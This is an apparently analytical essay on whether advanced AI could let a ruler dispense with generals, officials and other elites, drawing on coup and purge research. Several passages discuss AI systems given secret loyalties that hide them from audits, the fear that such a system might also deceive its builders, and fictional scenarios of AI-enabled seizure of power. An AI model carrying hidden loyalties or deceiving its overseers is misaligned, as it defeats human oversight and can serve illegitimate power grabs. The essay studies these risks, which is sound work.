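Taxes might eventually matter less to a ruler. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and run its household. The state has no sales to tax, and the family needs very little from anyone else. A ruler who did the same on a national scale would care about land, energy and machines, and might take them directly.

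### Advice and legitimacy

Ministers, lawyers, economists and military planners advise a ruler. Each has little power over him, because he can usually consult someone else, but they benefit from his inability to judge complicated questions himself. To replace them, AI would have to advise him at least as well, and he would need some reason to believe that nobody had biased it. Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because it is hard to set up training that shows the consequences of a political plan. But AI would not need to be brilliant at strategy to replace a transport minister. Many senior posts are also rewards for loyal supporters, and a ruler who no longer had to reward loyalty could leave them empty.

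A ruler's legitimacy comes from judges, legislators, religious leaders, newspaper owners and others whose acceptance of him persuades people to obey without force. They can withdraw that acceptance. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. AI could help a ruler in that position by persuading the public directly. It could also do the work of people who refused to cooperate, so that their refusal mattered less.

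AI cannot fully replace a judge's approval, however, because her approval carries weight only if she might have refused. A ruler could come to depend less on legitimacy, but he could not get it from a system that always agreed with him. Davidson thought that even a president with a robot army would avoid unnecessary force, since public acceptance would still be useful. Judges and legislators might therefore keep their positions for years after losing the power to stop a ruler.

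Carvalho summarises a long tradition of political thought that sees elections as a way for elite factions to share power, with the vote deciding which faction governs next. He warns that AI could unite the interests of a narrow elite and lead its members to abandon elections. Rival factions would then lose their chance of returning to office.

### The order of replacement

A ruler probably could not replace all these people at the same time. Clerks and advisers look easiest to replace, and commanders of human troops look among the hardest. Selectorate theory implies that a ruler pays his last few supporters more and more until he stops needing them, so a commander's rising income would not mean that she is safe.

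### Chips, power and repairs

One objection is that AI depends on people. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Among them, Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Data centres also need electricity, cooling and repairs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring, proposes using this dependence as a safeguard. Data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain would be distributed across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them all.

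The strength of this safeguard depends on how quickly a supplier could do damage. Electricity workers could shut down a data centre within minutes, but there are many of them, and a ruler with loyal forces could guard the power station and hire replacements. ASML would be nearly impossible to replace, but if it stopped deliveries, existing chips would keep working for years. A boycott would cause the ruler to fall behind foreign competitors, which is serious, but it probably would not remove him from office.

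Forethought expects that robots could eventually do the physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots would first have to become much more capable, and replacing everyone involved in mining, power generation and chipmaking would presumably take much longer than replacing office workers, so the objection may hold for some time.

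But it does little for most of today's elites. It protects technicians, a few suppliers and foreign governments. For example, a Dutch company's ability to withhold a lithography machine gives an American hospital owner no influence over her ruler.

### The people who build and check the AI

People would also be needed to train the AI systems, decide whom they obey and check that they do. Davidson told AXRP that the most important staff would be those who shape a model's behaviour late in training and those who test it for hidden goals. He argued that companies should keep the two teams' work separate. Such staff could become a new core elite, in which a few dozen engineers, most of them unknown to the public, might have the kind of influence that generals have now.

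Forethought answers that AI could eventually do AI research as well. In one of its fictional scenarios, Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US government AI project and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. When he turns the military's machines against the president, the generals cannot override his orders. Reeves no longer needs engineers because he understands the technology and has AI that can do their work.

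A president would find this harder. If he dismissed all the engineers, he would have to trust the AI's assurance that it was still obedient or have another AI system check. He might prefer to keep three or four experts who distrust one another. They would have real power over him, but almost everyone who is now powerful would still be excluded. The objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that the winning coalition would shrink to zero, but little reason to expect it to stay large.

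### Why a ruler might not trust the machines

A ruler could not simply assume, as this inquiry does, that AI does what its controllers want. Filan said in the AXRP interview that if a company managed to give an AI system a secret loyalty, it would have learned that AI can hide its loyalties, and should worry that the system was deceiving the company as well. Filan thought even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter executives who already have comfortable lives.

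Davidson was not convinced, because a system that can deceive people might still have no tendency to do so, and the company might have better tests than outsiders. He also expected companies to deploy their systems widely whether or not they planned a coup, in which case the plot might not add much risk. But he agreed that leaders who were seriously worried about losing control of AI would hesitate to put it in charge of weapons.

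A ruler would also have to consider that human officers could betray him. Suppose, hypothetically, that he sees a 5 percent chance that the machines will ever turn on him and a 3 percent chance each year that his officers will. Over ten years, the risk from the officers comes to about 26 percent, so he should choose the machines. In practice, he would have little basis for estimating the risk from the machines, since rulers have centuries of experience with disloyal officers but none with robot armies. A cautious ruler might therefore keep human commanders who could disable the machines, and those commanders would stay in the core elite for as long as he remained unsure.

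### Rival developers and open-weight models

Competition between AI developers could also prevent one group from gaining control. Davidson noted that several companies supply a modern military, so weapons makers would have to collude to stage a coup. They would also need soldiers to use the weapons. AI might remove the need for soldiers, but a government could still buy its military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends.

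Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that court rulings have left the US government with only a narrow path to regulating such models. A president or chief executive could therefore have trouble keeping advanced AI from everyone else.

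Carvalho considers what would happen if human-level AI became cheap to develop and run anywhere, which he thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Leading AI companies could then no longer threaten opponents by cutting off their access, but AI would still replace human labour. He expects the winners to be people with established networks and capital, who could use AI to gain market power. That group is wider than the leaders of a few AI companies, but it excludes most senior officials and officers, who live on salaries.

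Open models make it harder to monopolise advice and information, but they do much less to prevent a monopoly of force. An opposition leader could use one to plan a campaign or search government records for corruption. But she could not load it onto the army's drones, which run whatever software the government installs. Running millions of copies would also require data centres that she does not have.

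Competition among AI companies makes it harder for one of them to dominate everyone else, but it also weakens each owner's position with a ruler. A ruler who can choose between three suppliers does not need any particular one, so each chief executive is about as replaceable as a general once a second officer has learned to command his troops.

### Three routes to control

Different elites would end up in the ruling circle depending on who started the process. A head of state begins with legal authority and an army. Davidson told AXRP that such a leader could openly demand loyal AI, giving an official justification at each step. He thought countries such as China and Russia were at especially high risk because their leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power.

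The leaders of an AI company begin with control of the most capable systems, but not of the state. They would have to get the government and military to adopt AI with a hidden loyalty, and somebody might discover that loyalty years later with a better test. Armed forces also use hundreds of different systems, and their security staff already look for foreign interference. Davidson considered these serious obstacles and was unsure whether the plan would be possible.

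AI companies could come to dominate the economy gradually, without anyone plotting it, and Carvalho describes how this could happen in the United States. In this scenario, the government exempts AI companies from ordinary regulation to help them compete with China, and its backing lets them borrow cheaply. They buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms. Businesses that have dismissed their own workers and reorganised around AI then have to accept whatever prices the AI companies charge. Because the technology is important to national security, the companies gradually merge with the military and intelligence agencies. Carvalho warns that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon", and presents the scenario as an extreme possibility that deserves attention.

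The table below is a judgement about who would be inside and outside in each case. The middle column lists people who would keep their position only until AI could do their work.

| Route | Probably inside | Inside for a time | Probably outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | The ruler and a few advisers or relatives | Some commanders, AI executives and engineers | Legislators, judges, most officials and officers, nearly all billionaires |
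| AI company's leadership | The chief executive and a few colleagues | Trusted technical staff and sympathetic officials | The head of state, generals, rival AI companies, most of the company's own employees and shareholders |
| Gradual economic dominance | Controlling owners of AI, chip and energy companies, with allied politicians and security chiefs | Senior managers, professionals and owners of businesses that depend on AI | Most officials and officers, owners of businesses that the AI companies displace |

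Only the economic route could leave a substantial number of wealthy people among the winners, and even there it helps to own the right assets. Under the other two routes, shares in the winning company might be worth very little, since shareholders do not give orders to its AI. The table also suggests that heads of state and AI executives have particular reason to fear each other, because either could be at the centre of the new order or completely excluded from it.

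### The position in late 2026

No government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI. The United States still has more than a million people on active military duty, and people command its forces. When Forethought published its report in 2025, military AI systems followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The cases that Sania and colleagues studied suggest that human responsibility can be weak in practice, but people still operated the systems. AI companies also rely on their employees to choose projects, direct the AI's work and check the results. For now, nearly all of the people described here as replaceable are still needed, and the premise that AI can replace them is still a prediction.

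There is better evidence about how the owners of AI companies would fare against a government. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

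It did so that same day. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the order had arrived in the afternoon and had not specified the national security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but said it should do so through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The administration blamed the company. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official saying that Anthropic's response to concerns about vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after what Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) describes as a review of those concerns.

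Anthropic's leaders controlled some of the world's most capable AI, but this gave them no way to resist, because the company depends on employees, customers, banks and data centres, and nearly all of these would obey a government order. This supports placing AI executives in the middle column of the table when a head of state is in charge.

However, the government only stopped people from using the models. It did not take them over or show that it could run them without Anthropic's staff, and it restored access after 18 days. Anthropic also chose to comply, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused, or what a company with its own automated factories and robots could do.

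The government's power over AI companies also has an unclear legal basis. Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for vetting the most advanced models up to a month before release. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that this earlier order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. An AI company that satisfies the administration today therefore has little assurance that the same conduct will be acceptable next year.

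## Whether a ruler can make a lasting promise to allies

Anyone who helps a ruler to power faces a commitment problem. They cannot rely on the ruler's promises, because he may later gain by breaking them and nobody can enforce them. Suppose the leader of a coup offers a general the defence ministry for life in return for the support of his troops. The offer may be sincere, but after the coup the new ruler might prefer to give the ministry to his brother, and the general cannot sue because the ruler now appoints the judges. An AI company that gets on well with one administration faces a mild form of the same problem.

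The third premise, that a ruler who needs nobody will not reliably keep sharing, depends partly on whether he can make a lasting promise to his allies. If allies could secure their share while he still needed them, it would matter much less that he stopped needing them later.

### The threat of rebellion

Some agreements between dictators and their allies last for decades. Milan Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, attributes this to the allies' ability to rebel. A dictator can take more than his agreed share of power, for instance by putting his own men in charge of the secret police. His allies can deter him by threatening a coup. But coups are dangerous, and allies often have only hints of what he is doing, so they may tolerate small encroachments. If each one makes a coup less likely to succeed, he can eventually become so strong that they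 no longer dare to try. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while the threat restrains the ruler, and an established dictatorship once it does not.

Suppose a ruler promises an ally a position worth 100 to him. A successful coup would secure the full 100 for the ally, and a failed one would leave him with nothing. If a coup has a 60 percent chance of success, rebelling is worth 60 to him, so the ruler can cut his position to 60 without provoking him. If the ruler then spends what he has taken on a presidential guard and the chance of success falls to 30 percent, he can cut the position to 30. With an army of loyal machines, the chance might be 1 percent, and he could cut it to 1. The original promise doesn't limit any of these cuts.

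The threat has certainly been real. In his book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted how dictators lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish what had happened to 303 of them:

| How the dictator lost office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
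| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count shows that the people around a dictator have been much more dangerous to him than the public has. It doesn't show that two-thirds of all dictators fall to coups, because it leaves out those who died naturally in office or left under the regime's own rules. The danger from insiders gives a dictator a reason to pay them, but also to replace them first if he ever can.

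### Councils, parties and courts

Allies are in a stronger position if they can see what the ruler is doing. Boix and Svolik (2009) ask why so many dictatorships set up institutions that might constrain their leaders. From 1950 to 1990, between 80 and 90 percent of dictatorships had at least one political party, and many of the others had a ruling council or similar body. Regular meetings let allies compare what they know, which makes them less likely to miss a real grab for power or to start a coup over a rumour. In this theory, the institutions constrain the ruler only while the allies could still rebel.

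A party can also make promises more believable than the dictator's own word. Beatriz Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that this works if the party actually controls who gets political posts and people expect it to last. A young official can then wait ten years for a governorship without relying on the dictator to remember or like him. The dictator accepts the arrangement because it makes conspiracies and coups less likely. The usual example is Mexico, where one party held the presidency for 71 years and, for most of that time, each president left after a single six-year term.

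Rulers may therefore want to be bound by their promises. In *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Roger Myerson considers leaders who need supporters to win contests for power. A leader whom nobody can hold to account will be tempted to cheat each supporter after the victory. Supporters expect this, so he can recruit only limited support. He does better if he gathers them into a court, where cheating one would alarm the rest and might bring him down. His reputation for rewarding supporters as promised then becomes one of his most valuable assets.

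Myerson's solution depends on the leader having to fight again. If AI let him win every later contest without supporters, he could cheat all of them without consequence. Magaloni's party would weaken for a related reason, since it can reward people with state posts only while there are posts for people to fill. So the existing methods of making a dictator's promises credible all seem to rely on his need for other people, which AI might remove.

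### Allies who cannot trust one another

The threat of rebellion is weaker if the rebels expect to turn on one another afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the group's total can remove everyone else. Nobody can make a binding promise. The survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible.

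They also know that the same rule will apply after the purge, so nobody will join if he would be removed next. Therefore, only a stable subgroup will remove the others. A subgroup is stable if no smaller stable subgroup within it holds more than half of its power. One person alone is always stable.

In a group of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two have a majority of the total of 12. The members with 3 and 4, for example, could remove the member with 5. But the member with 4 would then have more than half of the remaining 7 and could remove his partner, so the member with 3 foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, and no member has a majority alone, so all three stay.

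If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and the original three, with 12 between them, have a majority. They can trust one another as much as before, so they remove the newcomer, even though he is twice as strong as any of them. He can't save himself by offering one or two of them a better deal, because they couldn't trust him to keep it. He would have more than half of the power in any such alliance and could remove his partners.

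The result is different if one of the original three becomes stronger. If the member with 3 rises to 10, as he might with an army of loyal AI systems, he has 10 of a total of 19 and can remove the other two by himself.

Suppose the ruler's power is growing and has reached 8. The other two members have 9 between them, so they could still remove him if they acted soon. But the member with 4 refuses to take part, because the member with 5 would remove him next. The original model holds everyone's power fixed and does not cover this kind of foresight. Foresight might not help the allies much, since the member with 4 would lose either way and would probably prefer to lose later. The ruler becomes unassailable partly because his allies cannot make lasting promises to each other.

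The fourth member was worse off because he faced three people who could trust one another. A newcomer to that group with a power between 5 and 12 would be removed, but one with more than 12 could remove everyone else. An AI executive or security chief who was building a loyal force would therefore be in the most danger when the force was large but not yet overwhelming. He would have good reason to build it secretly or very fast.

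Unlike in the model, real elites do not know exactly how much power each of them has, and a majority of force does not guarantee a successful purge. But one condition from the model still applies, which is that allies can restrain a ruler only if they could remain allies after removing him.

### Armies that protect and threaten

A ruler's most dangerous allies usually command his army. An army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it has given officers much of their bargaining power. The ruler can weaken the army and risk defeat, or keep it strong and pay the officers well.

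Many rulers have accepted a worse army. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of recent research, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence among the common habits of dictators. This can do a ruler great harm. According to Shih, Zhang and Liu in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, Saddam Hussein put incompetent loyalists in crucial positions, and his government and army collapsed within three weeks of the American-led invasion of 2003.

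The dilemma may be less severe than it looks. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that officers who overthrow a government must then defeat its enemies, so a stronger foreign threat should make them more loyal. In this model, disloyalty becomes a problem when the ruler and his officers disagree about how serious the threat is, because he may then overestimate their reasons to stay loyal.

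Shih and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a dictator and his closest lieutenant, who can stay together for a long time with hardly any institutions to protect them, provided each still needs the other. Each has a skill that the other lacks, and some crises will destroy the regime unless someone with the right skill handles them. Every crisis the lieutenant resolves also makes him more dangerous, because he puts his own followers in key posts and learns the dictator's weaknesses, and he could eventually unseat the dictator. The dictator still hesitates to replace a proven lieutenant, partly because he cannot tell how good a new one is until the next crisis.

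Loyal machines would undo these arrangements. A robot army that obeyed only the ruler could be as strong as he liked without threatening him. He could test its abilities in exercises before a crisis and copy whatever worked. He would no longer have to keep his generals happy in order to fight a foreign enemy.

He would also gain something from partial automation. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on an international-relations blog, considers riot-control robots that still need people to supervise them remotely. These operators could be fewer than today's riot police, and their superiors could use digital records to watch them more closely. They could also work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could control them. Some operators might still refuse an order, but a mutiny would be much harder to organise.

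*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will leave authoritarian states less secure. It argues that strong states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines lack, and control people by threatening punishment, which machines do not fear. These states would also have more unemployed and angry citizens. But if the AI does what the ruler wants, he doesn't need to inspire or frighten it, and the angry citizens are the only remaining threat. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government.

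### Agreements that AI might enforce

So far AI has only made the ruler's promises less reliable, but it might also make possible promises that no court or army could guarantee. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI systems might be able to enforce deals forever, though it was unclear whether this would be technically possible. She worried that a few powers could use such a deal to divide the world's resources among themselves permanently. The same possibility is encouraging to someone deciding whether to help a ruler. A general could refuse to hand over his troops until the ruler's drones were built never to attack him and to stop working if the ruler cut his share.

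This is the best reply to the third premise, and Myerson's point strengthens it. A leader who can bind himself can recruit more support, so the ruler might welcome a device that made him trustworthy.

The fullest discussion of such deals is Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Its main case is a bargain between the United States and China, but it says the reasoning could apply to companies, groups or individuals. Each country starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. On these assumptions, each would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while splitting the total evenly would give each 5,000.

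The same calculation can describe a would-be ruler and a group of allies who might still stop him. If his chance of winning without a deal is p, the least he will accept is 10,000 to the power of p.

| Ruler's chance of winning without a deal | Least he would accept | Most he would leave for the allies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |
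| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

A ruler who is 90 percent sure of winning would still accept an even split, which is better for his allies than they might expect. But their position weakens quickly as his confidence rises over the last few percentage points. It would be worse from the start if he valued every unit equally, as a man with very large ambitions might. He would then leave them at most about 1,000 units at 90 percent and 100 units at 99 percent. In either case, the allies have to bargain before he is secure, and they have to judge how close he is while he has every reason to hide it.

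### How an agreement could hold

Forethought describes several ways to enforce such a bargain. The simplest is for the parties to grow stronger at the same pace, so that neither can ever win with a single betrayal and each can punish small violations. They must be able to observe each other's strength and care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties worked roughly this way, with satellites and inspections. An ally who kept command of half the drones would rely on the same method. Forethought acknowledges that it would probably be too fragile if one side could build a decisive weapon in secret.

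Each side could also have AI systems carry out the agreement, even against their builders' wishes. The ruler might install systems that would damage his own forces if he broke his word, and let his allies inspect those systems. Or the parties could build an enforcer together and give it enough force to deter any of them. Such a powerful enforcer has always been dangerous, because whoever captured it would win everything. Forethought thinks this may be less of a problem with AI, since all the parties would design the system and could, in principle, make it tamper-proof and easy to check.

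The allies would need to know that the system they inspected was the one in control. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that this would be easy. Modern AI systems are produced by large amounts of training, and their inner workings may be about as hard to read as a brain's. She notes that researchers still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, although they have mapped every connection. Even a perfectly transparent system could have changed something outside itself before the inspection began. She also thinks that differences in competence would make deception easier, and a ruler with better AI than his allies would have that advantage.

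Leskelä suggests that if the systems cannot read each other, the parties could pool their resources to build a much more capable arbitrator that verifies their promises. No one contributor could easily bias it in secret. The arbitrator would have to stay well ahead of everyone it judged, which might take more resources than the agreements were worth. She also considers a future in which early AI systems are superhuman in most respects but remain poor at making credible commitments until designers, or the systems themselves, rebuild them to be more transparent. That order would suit a ruler well, because AI could replace his allies before it could guarantee them anything.

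Loyalty also conflicts with enforcement in a more basic way. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that states and companies can carry out their agreements only through agents. Human agents sometimes refuse to break a law or a treaty, but an AI loyal only to the ruler would not refuse. For allies to rely on his promise, the ruler would have to give some of his AI systems orders that he could never withdraw, and so give up part of the security that made those systems attractive.

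An ally might try to arrange this without asking. Hadshar mentioned to Qureshi that a well-meaning AI company could secretly build its systems so that it could switch them off if a government used them to seize power. Her point was that audits for hidden loyalties would remove this safeguard along with the dangerous loyalties. A secret switch is also flawed as protection for an ally, because it can deter only a ruler who knows about it, and that ruler will look for it.

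The allies would also need to control the hardware. If the enforcer runs in a data centre surrounded by the ruler's forces, he can cut off its electricity, so the allies would need their own site, power supply and guards. Someone would also have to repair and update the system over the years. The allies could require every party's approval for changes, but then any one party could block a necessary repair, and the ruler could target whichever ally was easiest to bribe or frighten.

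Finally, the parties would have to agree on what counts as a violation. A guarantee of a general's title, salary and life is fairly easy to check, but a guarantee of his influence is not. An enforcer that checked only who held a seat would have found nothing wrong with the council in Hadshar's Apex story. Shih and colleagues suggest that Deng Xiaoping helped keep Chinese politics relatively stable by giving senior officials, including some the leadership had purged, very generous retirement benefits. An AI-enforced pension seems much more achievable than an AI-enforced share of power, but it would protect only an ally's living standard and perhaps his safety, not his political influence.

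Forethought is fairly unsure whether a large resource-sharing deal would be possible, though more hopeful than not. It suggests combining several methods so that no single one has to be perfect, but warns that leaders might reject the most promising ones as too strange or untested. Forethought's optimism seems more reasonable for two great powers than for a ruler and his generals. China would enter talks with its own territory, army and data centres, and could keep them if the talks failed. A general who commands troops only because the state employs him has much less to bargain with, and a minister has even less.

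### Who would be party to the deal

An enforceable agreement would protect the people who signed it, who would be those the ruler still needed at the time. They might include a few commanders, the heads of one or two AI companies and some engineers. The hospital owner with $4.4 billion would not be among them. The signatories could ask for secure property for everyone, but selectorate theory implies that a ruler with so few people to satisfy would find it cheaper to give them private guarantees.

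Binding promises could even make things worse for the people left out. In the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, all three members were safe because no two of them could trust each other. Suppose an AI system could guarantee that the members with 3 and 4 would never turn on one another. Together they have a majority of the power, and each would get a larger share of the benefits without the strongest member. They would sign the agreement and remove the member with 5.

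## What happened to officials and officers after coups and purges

Like the pair in that example, real rulers have removed many of their allies, and political scientists have counted some of these removals. The counts need careful interpretation because a minister who leaves office may not have been harmed.

A ruler purges members of the elite when he forces them out for political reasons, by dismissal, exile, prison or death. He replaces someone when another person takes over the job, which also happens when a minister retires or becomes an ambassador. He ignores people he neither needs nor fears, who keep their titles and houses but have no influence over him. Ignored people hardly appear in the data because nothing happens to them that a newspaper would report.

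### Purges of the inner circle

In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) followed the members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo, Hitler's cabinets, Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council and Chile's military junta. For each country they chose the body that made the decisions, which was often not the cabinet. They counted a member as purged only if the ruler expelled him from that body and from every other leadership post, and they recorded the worst punishment he suffered within three years.

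| | Members | Purged | Jailed | Executed | Exiled | Not punished further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the body when the regime began | 145 | 46 (32%) | 23 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Joined later | 427 | 45 (11%) | 8 | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| All | 572 | 91 (16%) | 31 | 22 | 10 | 28 |

About one member in six was purged, and about one in eleven was imprisoned or executed. These totals cover a member's whole time in the body, typically about five years. Among people who lost everything politically, prison or death was more common than a quiet retirement.

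Founding members were three times as likely to be purged as later members. Goldring and Matthews attribute this to founders' own power. They had bargained for their posts when the ruler needed them, filled their ministries with followers, and knew one another from the original conspiracy. Rulers usually jailed the founders they purged, perhaps because a prisoner cannot easily organise a revolt and does not become a martyr. In the 1970s, Angola's president Agostinho Neto expelled his former interior minister, Nito Alves, from the party leadership but let him go free. Alves then launched a coup. It failed, but his men killed seven senior hostages, and Neto had him executed.

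The other 84 percent were not necessarily safe. They include people who died in office, resigned or were still in office when the regime collapsed, such as a minister in Berlin in May 1945. The 16 bodies are not a random sample, and the Soviet Politburo alone supplies 160 of the 572 entries. Dropping each body in turn did not eliminate the difference between founders and later arrivals. The figures for punishment are less certain because they are based on only 91 people.

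### After a successful coup

Military officers who help a ruler seize power seem to be least safe in the first few years, even though the ruler has few other allies then.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, studied purges of military and security officers, and of the ministers in charge of them, under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. The study counts a dismissal, demotion or replacement as a purge if the victim was a popular rival, a critic or a suspected plotter, but not if he was merely incompetent. Leaders purged their armed forces in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one year in ten. In 303 of those years, the victims included people with no connection to the previous government.

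Sudduth's explanation, like Singh's account of coups, rests on what officers expect one another to do. A successful coup shows everyone that the army supports the new ruler, so for a while hardly anyone will join a plot against him, even if he starts dismissing the officers who put him in power. As time passes, the coup becomes weaker evidence of whom the army supports, and plotting becomes easier again.

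Sudduth sets this out in a two-period model. Suppose a coup against the new ruler would have a 20 percent chance of success today, and that the chance would recover to 60 percent in a few years if he did nothing. The officers will tolerate a purge that holds the later chance down to 20 percent, because waiting then leaves them no worse off than rebelling now. If a successful coup would be worth 90 to them, the ruler would eventually have had to pay them 54 to prevent one without the purge, but has to pay only 18 after it. He can carry out the purge openly, whereas the dictator in Svolik's account gains power over his allies through encroachments they cannot see clearly.

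The data fit this fairly well. Leaders who had taken power by coup were less likely than other leaders to lose it to another coup during roughly their first three years. They were also more likely to purge officers during roughly their first six years. Leaders who had come to power in other ways purged least at the beginning. Sudduth also estimated each leader's yearly risk of a coup and found that leaders purged more when that risk fell below the level normal for their country.

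Timing mattered greatly in individual cases. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry had him executed. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army rejected Musharraf's replacement and took over the government within 17 hours.

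Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied which individuals were most at risk after a coup. Their sample is 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power between 1948 and 2000 in coups that replaced the whole regime. They separated coup leaders from people who had played a minor part or none, and followed them until the first ruler left office. Rulers purged 31 of the 289, or 11 percent.

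| | Led the coup | Did not lead it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and security chiefs | 14 of 82 purged (17%) | 4 of 114 purged (4%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 purged (11%) | 12 of 84 purged (14%) |

Most officers kept their positions because they were useful to rulers who had to deal with protests and foreign enemies. Officers who had led a coup were just as useful, but they had also shown they were willing to overthrow a government. After adjusting for time in office, earlier purges and other factors, Goldring and Matthews estimate that these officers faced about a 6 percent risk of being purged each year, compared with about 0.5 percent for officers who had not led the coup. Civilians who had not led the coup faced a risk of about 5 percent a year, apparently because rulers could more easily do without them.

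The difference between the two kinds of officer is statistically significant, although the groups are small. Some of the juntas also lasted less than a week, which left little time to purge anyone. But the pattern fits what happened in Iraq after the 1968 coup. The new president, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, removed both generals who had led the coup with him. He exiled Hardan al-Tikriti, who was assassinated in Kuwait a year later, and sent Salih Ammash abroad as an ambassador. Al-Bakr kept Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup and had helped turn him against al-Tikriti. In 1979 Saddam forced al-Bakr to hand over all his positions.

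### After a failed coup

After a failed coup, the ruler knows that some of the people around him are disloyal, and everyone else has seen that he can survive an attack. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) examines how rulers use that advantage, based on the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies since the late 1960s. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an additional 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet compared with years without a coup attempt, or two to three extra ministers in a cabinet of 25.

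Rulers removed ministers selectively. Defence and foreign ministers were at much greater risk than others, and so were vice-presidents and deputy prime ministers, especially if they were new to the job or did not belong to the ruler's party. A veteran with a minor ministry was no more likely to lose it than in a normal year. Bokobza and colleagues call these removals purges, but they measured only whether ministers left the cabinet, so some of the extra departures may have been voluntary.

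Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis with different software and statistical methods and got much the same results. The effect was 9 to 13 percentage points when they compared years within the same country, and 6.5 to 8 points when they compared years under the same ruler. It was statistically insignificant in one demanding version that added measures of how far the ruler had split up his armed forces. When they replaced actual coup attempts with each country's estimated coup risk, the effect disappeared in the comparison of years under the same ruler. That would make sense if, as Sudduth argues, rulers hold back while a coup is a serious danger and act once the danger has passed.

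### Ordinary dismissals and reshuffles

Studies that look for purges will tend to make autocracy look violent. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, instead measured all movement in and out of autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020, covering 25,745 people and 402 leaders. On average, 22 percent of ministers left the cabinet for good each year, and 18 percent changed posts or came back after an absence. If the rate of permanent exits stayed constant, only 29 percent of a cabinet would remain after five years.

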